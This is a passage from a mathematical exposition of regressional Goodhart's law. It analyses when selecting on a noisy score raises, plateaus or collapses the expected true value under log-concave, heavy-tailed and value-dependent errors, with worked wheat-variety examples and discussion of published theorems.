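For an exponential error with mean μ, λ is 1/μ. For a Laplace error with scale b, λ is 1/b. For standard logistic, Gumbel and gamma errors, λ is 1. For normal errors and for Weibull errors with shape above 1, λ is infinite.

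Suppose first that λ is finite. At score s, the weight on a true value v is f_V(v) f_X(s − v). Dividing every weight by f_X(s) changes nothing, since the weights matter only relative to one another. The error's part of the weight is then

f_X(s − v) / f_X(s) = exp(φ_X(s) − φ_X(s − v))

As s grows, the slope of φ_X between s − v and s approaches λ, so this ratio approaches e^(λv). The density of V given the score therefore approaches one proportional to f_V(v) e^(λv), and

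m(s) → E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)]

provided that E[e^(λV)] is finite. (Taking the limit inside the integral is legitimate because the ratio is never above e^(λv) for positive v, and for negative v at high scores it shrinks exponentially as v falls. If the numerator of the limit is infinite, m(s) grows without limit.)

The limit is the mean of V after exponential tilting with strength λ. Tilting raises the mean of any V that is not constant, so the limit lies above E[V], as the no-collapse proof requires. But the limit can be finite even when V is unbounded above. A log-concave error therefore prevents collapse but still allows a plateau, where the company gains almost nothing by making its selection stricter.

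If E[e^(λV)] is infinite, m(s) grows without limit as s increases. The total weight also grows without limit, but the weight on true values below any fixed level stays bounded. Nearly all the weight therefore ends up above that level, however high it is.

There is no plateau below the top of V's range if λ is infinite either. For two true values v < w,

f_X(s − w) / f_X(s − v) ≥ exp((w − v) · φ_X′(s − w))

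and the right-hand side grows without limit as s rises. At high enough scores, the odds favour the higher of any two possible true values by any factor one likes, so m(s) rises to the upper end of V's range, whether that is finite or infinite. An error that can never exceed some level B has the same effect for a simpler reason. The true value must then be at least s − B.

The ceiling depends on how much V varies compared with the scale of the error's tail. The mean of the tilted distribution rises with λ at a rate equal to its variance, so for small λ

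ceiling ≈ E[V] + λ · Var(V)

When V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with mean 1, this approximation gives a ceiling of 0.5 + 1/12, or 0.583. The exact ceiling is 1/(e − 1), or 0.582. If the ceiling is already low, doubling the error's scale roughly halves the most that selection can add.

Replacing the threshold with a KL penalty does not raise this ceiling. The penalised optimum tilts the distribution of V with strength 1/β, and no optimum exists once 1/β exceeds λ. As the penalty weakens towards that point, the expected true value approaches the same ceiling as under the strictest threshold.

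### Exponential true values and errors

The exponential case has a closed form that shows both a plateau and unlimited growth. Let V be exponential with mean 1 and X exponential with mean μ. At score s, the weight on a true value v between 0 and s is proportional to

e^(−v) · e^(−(s − v)/μ)

which is proportional to e^(−κv) with κ = 1 − 1/μ. Averaging v with these weights gives

m(s) = 1/κ − s/(e^(κs) − 1)

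when κ is not zero, and s/2 when it is.

| Score | Expected true value, error mean 2 | Expected true value, error mean 1 | Expected true value, error mean 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 19.00 |

With an error mean of 2, m(s) levels off at 2. The general formula gives the same limit, because tilting an exponential variable with mean 1 by λ = 1/2 gives an exponential variable with mean 2. With an error mean of 1, each extra point of score adds half a point to the expected true value. With an error mean of 1/2, m(s) approaches s − 1, so at high scores each extra point adds nearly a full point of expected true value.

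The plateau limits the gain from stricter selection even at moderate cutoffs. With an error mean of 2, the top 10 percent of items have an expected true value of 1.82, the top 1 percent 1.97 and the top 0.1 percent just under 2.00. Testing a hundred times as many varieties to fill the same number of places raises the expected true value by less than 0.2. With an error mean of 1/2, the three values are 3.07, 5.31 and 7.60.

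In the case where m(s) approaches s − 1, the expected error levels off at 1. This is the plateau result with V and X exchanged. If V is log-concave with no upper limit and φ_V′ rises to a finite limit, the expected error levels off at the mean of X tilted by that limit, provided this mean is finite. The expected true value is the score minus the expected error.

Two errors with the same variance can give very different expected true values if their tails differ. Suppose V is exponential with mean 1, and the error is either exponential with mean 2 or normal with mean 0, each with variance 4. Tilting the normal error by 1 moves its mean from 0 to 4, so as the score s grows, the expected error approaches 4 and m(s) approaches s − 4. At a score of 10, the expected true value is about 6.0 with the normal error and 1.93 with the exponential one.

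### Normal true values with Laplace error

Suppose V is standard normal and the error is Laplace with scale b. Tilting a standard normal variable by λ moves its mean from 0 to λ. Here λ is 1/b, so the ceiling on the expected true value is 1/b.

Tweedie's formula with the roles of V and X exchanged gives m(s) at every score. When V is standard normal, m(s) is −(log f_U)′(s) for any error. For Laplace error, working out f_U leads to

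m(s) = (1/b) · (A − B)/(A + B)

A = e^(−s/b) · N(s − 1/b)

B = e^(s/b) · N(−s − 1/b)

where N is the standard normal distribution function. As s grows, B becomes negligible next to A, and m(s) approaches 1/b.

With b = 1, the error has a variance of 2. The table compares it with a normal error of the same variance, for which m(s) = s/3.

| Score | Expected true value, Laplace error | Expected true value, normal error |
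|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.33 |

Moderately high scores, up to almost 3, are stronger evidence of a high true value with the Laplace error, because more of its errors are very small. But more of its errors are also very large, so increases in an already high score add little to the expected true value. About 4 percent of items score 3 or more with the Laplace error, and selecting only the highest scorers among them raises the expected true value by less than 0.03.

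The slope at a score of 0 is about 0.53, although the curvature bound gives only zero. The bound does not count the kink at x = 0, where the Laplace potential has all its curvature. Many items with a score of 0 have a true value near zero, which puts their error near the kink, but hardly any items with a score of 10 have an error that small, because their true value would have to be about 10.

### Errors with tails lighter than any exponential

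Kwa and colleagues prove a result about unlimited growth that does not require a log-concave error. Their Theorem 6 assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞

It concludes that E[V | U > t] grows without limit as t rises. For a log-concave error with no upper limit, the ratio tends to e^(−λ), so the condition holds exactly when λ is infinite.

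The proof picks any level c and compares the selected items that have V < c with those that have V > c + 1. To pass the threshold t, an item of the first kind needs an error above t − c, while for an item of the second kind an error above t − c − 1 is always enough. The ratio of their numbers after selection is therefore at most

[P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)]

The first factor goes to zero, so the items with V < c become negligible compared with those with V > c + 1. Their average true value also stays at or above E[V | V < c], because selection on an independent error never lowers the expected true value within a group, so a few extremely bad items cannot pull the overall average down. The overall average therefore exceeds c once t is high enough, and c was arbitrary.

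*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an earlier version of the proof in its appendix and notes there that any fixed distance can replace the 1 in t + 1. This helps with errors that come in steps. For example, if an error takes only even whole-number values, the ratio for a distance of 1 equals 1 at every even t, but the ratio for a distance of 2 can still go to zero.

Exponential and Laplace errors are light-tailed under the usual definition but do not meet the condition of Theorem 6. For a Laplace error, the ratio in that condition tends to e^(−1/b), not zero. The theorem's conclusion also fails when V is standard normal, because the expected true value cannot exceed 1/b. A light-tailed error therefore does not guarantee that the expected true value grows without limit under threshold selection. The error's tail must be lighter than every exponential, or V must have a heavy enough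 tail.

Under Theorem 6, the expected true value eventually grows without limit as the threshold rises, though it may fall over some range of thresholds first. Efron's theorem guarantees that it never falls, but it may stop growing.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated 100 trials of best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, giving V a standard deviation of 2 and the error a standard deviation of 1. When the error was normal, the winner's true value rose steadily with n, whether V was normal or had a Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. For normal V, true value makes up four fifths of the winner's expected score at every n. For t-distributed V, Tweedie's formula implies that a very high winning score needs almost no correction, because the logarithm of a t density flattens in the tail.

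The expected true value can grow without limit but very slowly. Suppose that V has a density proportional to exp(−v⁴) and the error is normal with variance 4. Given a high score s, the density of V peaks where the derivative of v⁴ + (s − v)²/8 is zero, which means 4v³ = (s − v)/4. The expected true value m(s) is therefore roughly the cube root of s/16, so the score has to rise about eightfold for m(s) to double.

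The limit of m(s) can also be infinite without mattering in practice. Suppose V is standard normal and the error is Laplace with b = 1, as before, but the measuring equipment cannot produce an error above 50 or below −50. This truncated error is still log-concave, and because it has a maximum, m(s) now grows without bound. But m(s) stays at about 1 for scores from 5 to about 49, and fewer than one item in 10²⁰ scores higher than that.

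## What goes wrong when the error is not log-concave?

With independent log-concave error, stricter selection may stop raising the expected true value, but it never lowers it. With other errors, stricter selection can lower it. Sometimes m(s) dips at middling scores and then recovers, but it can also fall back until the very highest scorers are no better than average.

### Every other error fails for some true values

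Suppose that a continuous error density f_X is not log-concave. Then there are an error x and a distance d for which

f_X(x)² < f_X(x − d) · f_X(x + d)

Let V be 0 or d with equal probability. At a score of x, the odds that V = d are f_X(x − d)/f_X(x). At the higher score x + d, they are f_X(x)/f_X(x + d), which is smaller by the inequality. Since m(s) is d times the probability that V = d, m is lower at x + d than at x. So among errors with continuous densities, only the log-concave ones guarantee that m never decreases as the score rises, whatever the distribution of V.

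Suppose the true value V is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the error is standard Cauchy, with density proportional to 1/(1 + x²). The odds in favour of V = 1 are 10/5 = 2 at a score of 3 and 17/10 = 1.7 at a score of 4, so the expected true value drops from 0.67 to 0.63.

A V with only two possible values may look contrived, but a narrow bell curve does the same job. Let V be normal with mean μ and a small variance ε². Whatever the score, V stays close to μ and the error stays close to s − μ, where φ_X′ is nearly a straight line. The covariance formula for the slope then gives

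m′(s) ≈ ε² φ_X″(s − μ)

This is negative wherever log f_X curves upwards, so m(s) can fall even when V is log-concave. The fall is gentle, though. For a standard Cauchy error, φ_X″ is never below −1/4, so if the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, m(s) falls by at most about 0.0025 for each point of score.

### When m(s) rises anyway

For a particular V, log-concave error is sufficient but not necessary for m(s) to be nondecreasing. If V and X have the same distribution, m(s) = s/2 by symmetry, even when both are Cauchy, whose density is not log-concave.

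Normal true values allow an exact criterion. If V has mean μ and variance σ², Tweedie's formula with the roles of V and X exchanged gives m(s) = μ + σ² φ_U′(s), and so

m′(s) = σ² φ_U″(s)

Here φ_U is the potential of the score. So when V is normal, m never decreases if and only if the score's density is log-concave. Adding V to the error smooths the error's density, and enough smoothing can make the score's density log-concave even when the error's density is not.

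Suppose the error is an equal mixture of two normals with means −3 and 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The means are twelve standard deviations apart, and such a mixture is log-concave only if they are at most two apart. If the true value V is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², the score is a mixture with the same means but with component variance σ² + 0.25, which is log-concave once σ² + 0.25 is at least 9. So if the true values of a company's varieties have a standard deviation of about 2.96 or more, a higher score still means a higher expected true value. With a Cauchy error, the score is not log-concave for any normal V, because it has the same heavy tail as the error.

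### A dip without collapse

Now keep the same error, but let V be standard normal. Perhaps half the plots lie on rich soil and half on poor soil, and nobody wrote down which. If the company knew that a plot was on rich soil, its expected true value at score s would be 0.8(s − 3), since V accounts for 1/1.25 of the remaining variance. On poor soil it would be 0.8(s + 3). The odds of rich soil at score s are e^(4.8s). Averaging the two cases gives

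m(s) = 0.8(s − 3 tanh 2.4s)

| Score | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 1.56 |
| −0.5 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.60 |
| 1 | −1.56 |
| 3 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5.60 |

A score of −0.5 most likely belongs to an excellent variety on poor soil, and a score of 0.5 to a bad variety on rich soil. The expected true value falls by 3.2 points between these two scores. A variety has to score 5 to have the same expected true value as one that scored −0.5. Beyond a score of about 1, poor soil is so unlikely that m(s) is nearly 0.8(s − 3), which grows without limit.

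The score of 0.5 is above average, yet it points to a true value below average. Chambers and Healy, in *Updating Toward the Signal*, prove that this cannot happen if V and X are independent with finite means, the error has mean zero, and both densities are symmetric with a single peak. In that case m(s) always lies between E[V] and s. The soil error is symmetric but has two peaks. (Their result doesn't make m monotone. It only keeps m(s) on the correct side of the average.)

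Thresholds suffer from the dip too. When V is standard normal, m(s) equals −f_U′(s)/f_U(s), and averaging this over all scores above t leaves

E[V | U ≥ t] = f_U(t) / P(U ≥ t)

which is the hazard rate of the score. In the soil example, keeping the top 70 percent of varieties gives an expected true value of 0.25. Keeping the top half gives only 0.02, because a threshold at zero sorts the plots almost entirely by soil. Keeping the top quarter gives 0.71.

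Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, describe a journal editor with the same problem. Of the papers submitted, 10 percent deserve a C+, 40 percent a B−, 40 percent a B+ and 10 percent an A−. Referees grade a paper correctly 80 percent of the time, and otherwise give a grade two steps too high or too low, with equal chance. If the editor accepts only papers graded A or higher, the journal takes 5 percent of submissions, and four fifths of the accepted papers deserve only a B+. If the editor also accepts papers graded A−, the journal takes 13 percent of submissions, and about 31 percent of the accepted papers deserve a B+. Lowering the standard therefore raises both the number of accepted papers and their average quality.

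Raising the threshold can lower the expected true value from almost the best possible V to the overall average, E[V]. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for every bounded V that is not constant, some independent symmetric error has this effect. Their construction uses an error that is almost always zero. For example, suppose V is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error is 1 on one plot in a thousand, −1 on another one in a thousand, and zero on the rest. A threshold of 0.9 gives an expected true value of about 0.95. At a threshold of 1, only the plots with an error of 1 pass, whatever their true value, so the average is 0.5. The standard deviation of this error is less than 0.05, so even an accurate measurement can produce the drop if the rare errors are large enough to lift ordinary items above the best ones.

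Lagziel and Lehrer also show that raising a threshold can't reduce the expected true value by more than the difference between the largest and smallest possible errors. It can't reduce it at all while the threshold stays below E[V] plus the smallest possible error. Such losses are therefore a problem for selective screening, and less of a concern when the aim is only to weed out the worst items. In an online appendix, Lagziel and Lehrer show that such errors also exist for unbounded V with a finite mean, using an error that is −n, 0 or n with equal probability, for some large n. With standard normal V and n = 100, raising the threshold from 0 to 10 reduces the expected true value from 0.27 to practically zero.

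### Reversing the order for every bounded true value

Milgrom's converse takes an error without a monotone likelihood ratio and gives a V for which a higher score fails to be better news. Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, start from V instead. They show that for any bounded, non-constant V, some error makes a higher score strictly worse news, meaning that the distribution of V at the lower score stochastically dominates the distribution at the higher one. The error can even be symmetric with a single peak.

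One error can even do this for every V on a given interval. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, builds it from a slope and a flat stretch. For V between 0 and 1, let

f_X(x) = 1 − (2/3)x for x from 0 to 1

f_X(x) = 1/3 for x from 1 to 2

At a score of 2, the error lies on the flat stretch whatever the true value is. All true values therefore get the same weight, and m(2) = E[V]. At a score of 1, a true value of v implies an error of 1 − v, which has density (1 + 2v)/3. Higher true values get more weight, so m(1) exceeds E[V]. If V is uniform, m(1) is 0.58 and m(2) is 0.50. The density never rises, and its logarithm is concave on each piece. Log-concavity fails only at x = 1, where the density abruptly stops falling and becomes flat.

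Heinsalu gets the same reversal for thresholds by using an error whose tail probability has the shape of this density. With probability 2/3 the error is uniform between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is 2. An item with true value v then passes a threshold of 1 with probability (1 + 2v)/3. It passes a threshold of 2 only if its error is 2, which is equally likely for all items.

These reversals concern two chosen scores, but a log-convex tail can reverse the ordering throughout a range of scores. Suppose that V never exceeds some level b and that log f_X is convex for all errors above x*. At any score above b + x*, every possible true value requires an error in the convex region. The inequality with four errors from the proof of Efron's theorem is then reversed, so the higher of any two scores in this range is either worse news than the lower one or equally good. For Cauchy error, x* is 1, and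 for Student's t, it is √ν. Heinsalu proves this result with derivatives and includes exponential error as an example, although in that case the two scores are equally good news.

The reversal can also happen with a light-tailed error, such as a gamma error with shape 1/2 and scale 1, which is log-convex. If V is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected true value is 0.75 at a score of 1 and 0.61 at a score of 2. At higher scores it keeps falling towards 0.58, which is still above the overall average of 0.5. It stays above average because the tail of the error shrinks like an exponential, so a very high score is still more likely when the true value is higher.

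Heinsalu applies this to tax evasion, where declared wealth is true wealth minus whatever the taxpayer hides. The large errors here are negative, so low scores are the misleading ones. Heinsalu cites data from Alstadsæter and colleagues in which the tenth of people who declared the least wealth had more total wealth than the next tenth up. The data fit the pattern but don't establish its cause, because wealthier people are also more likely to hide wealth.

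### Collapse with a heavy-tailed error

At very high scores, a log-concave error with no upper bound tilts the distribution of V with a strength equal to the limiting slope of φ_X. The slope of the Cauchy potential, 2x/(1 + x²), goes to zero as x grows, so the tilting disappears in the limit and m(s) returns to E[V].

Let V be standard normal and X standard Cauchy. Then m(s) equals φ_U′(s). Far in the tail, the density of the score is close to that of the error, so m(s) is close to 2/s.

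| Score | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

A variety with a true value of 0 needs an error of 10 to score 10, and one with a true value of 1 needs an error of 9. The smaller error is only about 1.23 times as likely, so the score is hardly any evidence for a true value of 1 over 0. A variety with a true value of 5 would need an error of 5, which is much more likely, but such varieties are far too rare to matter.

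The expected true value of varieties that score above a threshold t is again the hazard rate of the score, which is close to 1/t for large t. The best threshold is about 1.3, which keeps the top 26 percent of varieties and gives an expected true value of 0.55. A company that kept only the top 1 percent would get an expected true value of only 0.03.

Philip Dawid studied this limit in his 1973 *Biometrika* paper "Posterior expectations for large observations". Roughly, his conditions require that f_X(s − v)/f_X(s) approach 1 for every fixed v as s grows, and that the ratio not become so large at extreme v that those values distort the average. The distribution of V given the score then returns to the original distribution of V. For a standard Cauchy error, the ratio never exceeds 2 + v² at any score, so m(s) returns to E[V] for every V with a finite third absolute moment, which includes every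 log-concave V.

Statisticians who followed Dawid often wanted this behaviour. They regard an extreme observation as a conflict between the data and prior beliefs, and choose heavy-tailed distributions so that the calculation discards the less credible source. O’Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs of such rejection, from a single observation up to models with many parameters, and note that the theory does not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, study the problem using the class of distributions that also appears in the collapse theorem below.

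On this view m(s) should come back down, because a score of 100 from a field with Cauchy errors is almost no evidence about the wheat. The loss comes from continuing to rank varieties by U. If the company knew the two distributions, it could rank the varieties by m(U) instead and prefer scores near 2.5, where the expected true value is 0.75.

If m, the expected true value at an exact score, returns to E[V] at high scores, it must fall somewhere, because it exceeds E[V] at some lower scores. Hwang and Stefanski prove that in regression with measurement error, for a general class of heavy-tailed errors, the average response is not a monotone function of the recorded value, even though the average response rises with the true value V. So if a benefit seems to tail off at high recorded doses, measurement error may be the cause.

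### A theorem about collapse

Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues gives general conditions for collapse under threshold selection. Let V and X be independent, and suppose that V has a finite mean. The error has to be subexponential, which means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂ from the same distribution,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞

The probability that at least one of two errors exceeds x is about 2P(X > x) when x is large. So the condition means that when the sum of two errors exceeds a large x, one of them almost certainly exceeds x by itself. Lognormal and Pareto errors are subexponential, and so are errors whose tail probability falls like exp(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1. All subexponential errors are heavy-tailed, and the only heavy-tailed errors that aren't subexponential have rather artificial distributions.

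The last condition is that the tail of V be sufficiently lighter than that of the error. For some p > 1,

t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞

The conclusion is that E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V], the worst outcome possible with independent error.

The proof compares each true value's chance of passing the threshold with the chance for a true value of zero:

Q_t(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t)

The expected true value above the threshold is the average of v weighted by f_V(v) Q_t(v). If Q_t were 1 everywhere, this average would be E[V]. To show that the effect of Q_t's departures from 1 on the average goes to zero as t grows, Kwa and colleagues choose a function h(t) that goes to infinity very slowly and split the range of V at −h(t), h(t) and t − h(t).

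Between −h(t) and h(t), the error's tail is so flat that Q_t is close to 1. As t grows, this interval contains nearly all of V's distribution. Below −h(t), Q_t is at most 1, and the part of V's distribution there contributes less and less to the mean.

An item with a true value between h(t) and t − h(t) passes only if its error is also fairly large. Under the subexponential condition, two moderately large quantities occurring together are much rarer than one enormous error. An item with a true value above t − h(t) needs little or no error to pass. Such items could have a large effect on the average because their true values are about as large as t or larger, so the tail of V must be lighter than the error's tail by more than a factor of t. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* explains the result in terms of selection pressure: ever larger errors require relatively little additional pressure,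 while ever larger true values require more and more, so in the limit all the pressure goes into the error.

An example on the boundary shows that the theorem needs the factor of t. Let the true value V and the error X both be Pareto, with P(V > t) = t^(−3) and P(X > t) = t^(−2) for t ≥ 1. The error has the heavier tail, so nearly all items above a high threshold t are there because of a large error. Their true values average 1.5, which is E[V]. But about one item in t is there because of a large true value, which averages about 1.5t, and these items add another 1.5 to the overall average. As t grows, the expected true value of the selected items approaches 3, twice the average over all items. If P(V > t) is t^(−4) instead, items with huge true values are too rare to affect the limit, the theorem applies, and the expected true value returns to E[V] = 4/3.

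## What if the error depends on the true value?

Randomly assigning varieties to plots stops the company from giving good varieties the better soil, but other parts of the error can still depend on the true value. For instance, pigeons may prefer the best wheat, or weak varieties may give more erratic harvests. The proof of the theorem relies on the error having the same density f_X for every true value V. If the density changes with V, log-concavity no longer guarantees that a higher score means a higher expected true value.

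### Correlated normal variables

Let V and X be jointly normal with mean 0, standard deviations σ and τ, and correlation ρ. Then m(s) is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of V with the score divided by the variance of the score:

m(s) = s · (σ² + ρστ) / (σ² + τ² + 2ρστ)

The denominator is a variance, so the slope is negative exactly when ρ < −σ/τ. Correlations cannot go below −1, so this can happen only if the error varies more than the true value.

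Take the running example, where V has variance 1 and X has variance 4, and suppose that pigeons eat 1.6 points of harvest for each extra point of true value. If the rest of the error is independent normal noise with variance 1.44, X still has variance 4, but its correlation with V is −0.8. The slope is (1 − 1.6)/(5 − 3.2), so

m(s) = −s/3

The top 1 percent of varieties by score now have an expected true value of −1.19, and the top 0.1 percent have −1.51. These are the figures for independent error with the sign reversed. Selecting a smaller top fraction lowers the expected true value without limit.

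V and X are each normal, with the same variances as before, and their joint density is log-concave because its logarithm is a constant minus a positive quadratic form in v and x. So m can fail to rise even when V and X are each normal and their joint density is log-concave.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, derive that E[V | U > t] is close to the slope above times t when t is large. They assume that V has a larger variance than X, which rules out a negative slope. Their summary is that dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect when goal and error are both light-tailed, but this relies on the variance assumption, as the pigeon example shows.

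They also find that a positive covariance lowers the expected true value of varieties that score above a given threshold. With variances of 4 for V and 1 for X, for example, raising the covariance from 0 to 1 lowers the slope from 0.80 to 0.71. But a positive covariance spreads out the scores, so more varieties pass the same threshold. If the company keeps the top 1 percent instead, the expected true value rises from 4.77 to 5.04.

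The correlation between V and the score among items above a threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises, because nearly all of those items only just pass it and so their scores vary little. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart, because the expected true value still grows without limit. With the variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance, scores above 20 have a standard deviation of only about 0.24, while the standard deviation of true values at a fixed score is 0.89. A company that measured the correlation only among items scoring above 20 would find about 0.2 and might wrongly conclude that the score had stopped working.

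### A condition that replaces independence

Saumard and Wellner give a condition on the joint density that does the work of independence and log-concave error together. Let φ(v, x) be minus the logarithm of the joint density of V and X. The condition is

∂²φ/∂x² − ∂²φ/∂v∂x ≥ 0

at every possible pair of a true value and an error. If it holds, the distribution of V at a higher score stochastically dominates the distribution at a lower one, so m never falls.

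The condition comes from the density of V among items with score s, which is proportional to exp(−φ(v, s − v)). As s rises, the logarithm of this density changes at the rate −∂φ/∂x, plus a term that is the same for all v. High true values become more likely relative to low ones if this rate increases with v. With the score fixed, x falls by one point for each point v rises, so the derivative of the rate with respect to v is ∂²φ/∂x² − ∂²φ/∂v∂x, where the first term comes from the fall in x and the second from the rise in v. The condition requires this derivative to be nonnegative, which is the monotone likelihood ratio again.

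When V and X are independent, the mixed derivative is zero and the condition reduces to φ_X″ ≥ 0, or log-concave error. In general, the earlier formula for the whole distribution of V becomes

d/ds P(V > v | U = s) = ∫ K_s(v, w) · [∂²φ/∂x² − ∂²φ/∂v∂x](w, s − w) dw

where K_s is the same nonnegative kernel as before. The distribution of V still cancels. One can write φ(v, x) as φ_V(v) plus the potential of the error given v, and both derivatives in the condition remove φ_V. So if the condition holds for one distribution of V, it also holds for any other on the same range, provided the error depends on V in the same way.

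The condition is easy to read when only the centre of the error moves with V. Suppose X = g(V) + ε, where ε is independent of V and log-concave with potential φ_ε. The left-hand side is then

(1 + g′(v)) · φ_ε″(x − g(v))

so it is enough that g′(v) ≥ −1. The average error may fall as the true value rises, but by no more than one point per point. For jointly normal variables, g′(v) is ρτ/σ, which gives ρ ≥ −σ/τ, in agreement with the slope. The pigeons violate the condition because they eat 1.6 points of harvest per point.

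The condition can also hold when the joint density is not log-concave. Saumard and Wellner give the Morgenstern copula as one example. A copula is a joint distribution in which each variable is uniform between 0 and 1, and this one has density

1 + θ(1 − 2v)(1 − 2x)

with θ between −1 and 1. The condition holds whenever θ ≥ 0. V and X play symmetrical roles here, so m(s) is s/2 for any θ and the average by itself reveals nothing about the condition. But one can keep the way the error depends on V and change the distribution of V. If θ ≥ 0, m still never falls. If θ = −1 and V is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, the odds in favour of 0.6 drop from 1.17 at a score of 0.8 to 0.86 at a score of 1.2.

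The condition also extends Hwang and Stefanski's result on regression with measurement error to dependent errors, as long as the response depends on the recorded value only through V.

Errors whose spread depends on V are more troublesome. Let X be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ(v) when V = v. The condition becomes

τ(v) + 2x · τ′(v) ≥ 0

A normal error can take any value, so the condition fails for some x wherever τ changes. If weak varieties are more erratic, τ′ is negative and the condition fails for large positive errors, which are the ones that produce high scores.

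### Unbiased errors

One might hope to drop independence and require only that the error be log-concave at each true value and average zero there. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Let V be standard normal, and let X be normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. (An error that is always zero has no density, but a normal error with a tiny variance gives the same limits.)

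They state that E[V | U ≥ t] tends to 0, but the limit is in fact 1. An item can pass a high threshold t in two ways. Either V itself is at least t, which has a probability that shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2), or V lies between −1 and 1 and the error supplies the rest, which shrinks only like exp(−(t − 1)²/8). Nearly all the selected items are therefore of the second kind. Among those, the density of V is proportional to

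f_V(v) · P(X ≥ t − v) for v between −1 and 1

As t grows, the normal tail again increasingly favours higher true values, so the selected ones concentrate just below 1. The paper's point still holds after the correction. With independent normal error of variance 4, the expected true value would grow without limit, but removing the error from the best and worst items caps it at 1.

With a small change, the expected true value of items above a high threshold falls all the way back to E[V], which is 0. Let the error have variance 4 when V ≤ 0 and be zero when V is positive. The items that reach a high threshold by error then all have true values of at most 0, and by the same reasoning those values cluster just below 0.

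| Threshold | Independent error | Error only if −1 ≤ V ≤ 1 | Error only if V ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.57 | −0.30 |
| 20 | 4.05 | 0.77 | −0.18 |
| 100 | 20.01 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The entries are expected true values above the threshold. At moderate thresholds, these are higher with either dependent error than with independent error, because neither dependent error affects the best varieties. But when only poor varieties have errors, the expected true value drops below zero at a threshold of about 2.6, then approaches 0 from below as the threshold rises. A company that kept fewer than about 3 percent of its varieties would do worse on average than if it had chosen them at random, which is impossible with independent error.

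Some gain from mild selection is guaranteed if the error averages zero at every true value. The error's covariance with V is then zero, so the covariance of m(U) with U is still Var(V), as in the proof that ruled out collapse. The score is therefore informative overall, although the highest scores may not be.

Replacing the threshold with a KL penalty does not help either. As the tilting strength λ increases, the expected true value still changes at a rate equal to the covariance of V with the score under the tilted distribution, but this covariance can be negative when the error depends on V. If only items with V ≤ 0 have an error, tilting multiplies their weight by an extra factor of exp(2λ²). The expected true value rises to about 0.33 near λ = 0.7, is negative by λ = 1.5, reaches −0.34 at λ = 2, and then slowly returns toward 0.

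The expected true value above the threshold can even fall without limit as the threshold rises, although the error is unbiased. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* poses this as an exercise, and its appendix solves it with an error that is equally likely to be large and positive or large and negative when V is very low. Such an error exists for any V with a finite mean and no lower bound.

For standard normal V, normal errors are enough. Let X be zero when V is positive, and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |V| when V is negative. An item with true value −y then needs an error of t + y to reach the threshold, and its probability density is governed by the factor

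exp(−y²/2 − (t + y)²/(2y²))

For large t, this is greatest when y is close to √t. Worse items are rarer but have wider errors, and the wider errors matter more as t rises. At a threshold of 100, the selected items have an average true value of about −10. The error has a light tail even when one pools all the varieties, so inspecting its overall distribution would not reveal the danger.

### An error that is largest for the worst items

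Majka and El-Mhamdi study a true value that cannot be negative and an error that tends to be large when the true value is small. In the simplest member of their family, V is exponential with mean 1, and X given V = v is 1 plus an exponential variable with mean 1/v. At each true value, the error is log-concave. Pooled over all true values, it has the heavy tail

P(X > x) = 1/x for x ≥ 1

because varieties with a true value near zero have enormous errors.

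For a true value v that needs some luck to pass the threshold t, the density of V multiplied by the chance of passing is

e^(−v) · e^(−v(t − v − 1)) = e^(−v(t − v))

Near v = 0 this is almost e^(−vt), an exponential curve with mean 1/t. Varieties good enough to pass without much luck are too rare to matter when t is large. So E[V | U > t] is close to 1/t and falls towards 0, the lowest value V can take, as t grows. With an independent heavy-tailed error, this expectation would have returned to E[V] = 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a fall to the minimum "strong" Goodhart.

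Here too, mild selection helps a little. The expected true value rises from 1 without selection to 1.13 at a threshold of 3, then falls to 0.71 at 5 and 0.12 at 10. About a tenth of all varieties score above 10, so selection need not be extreme to do this much harm.

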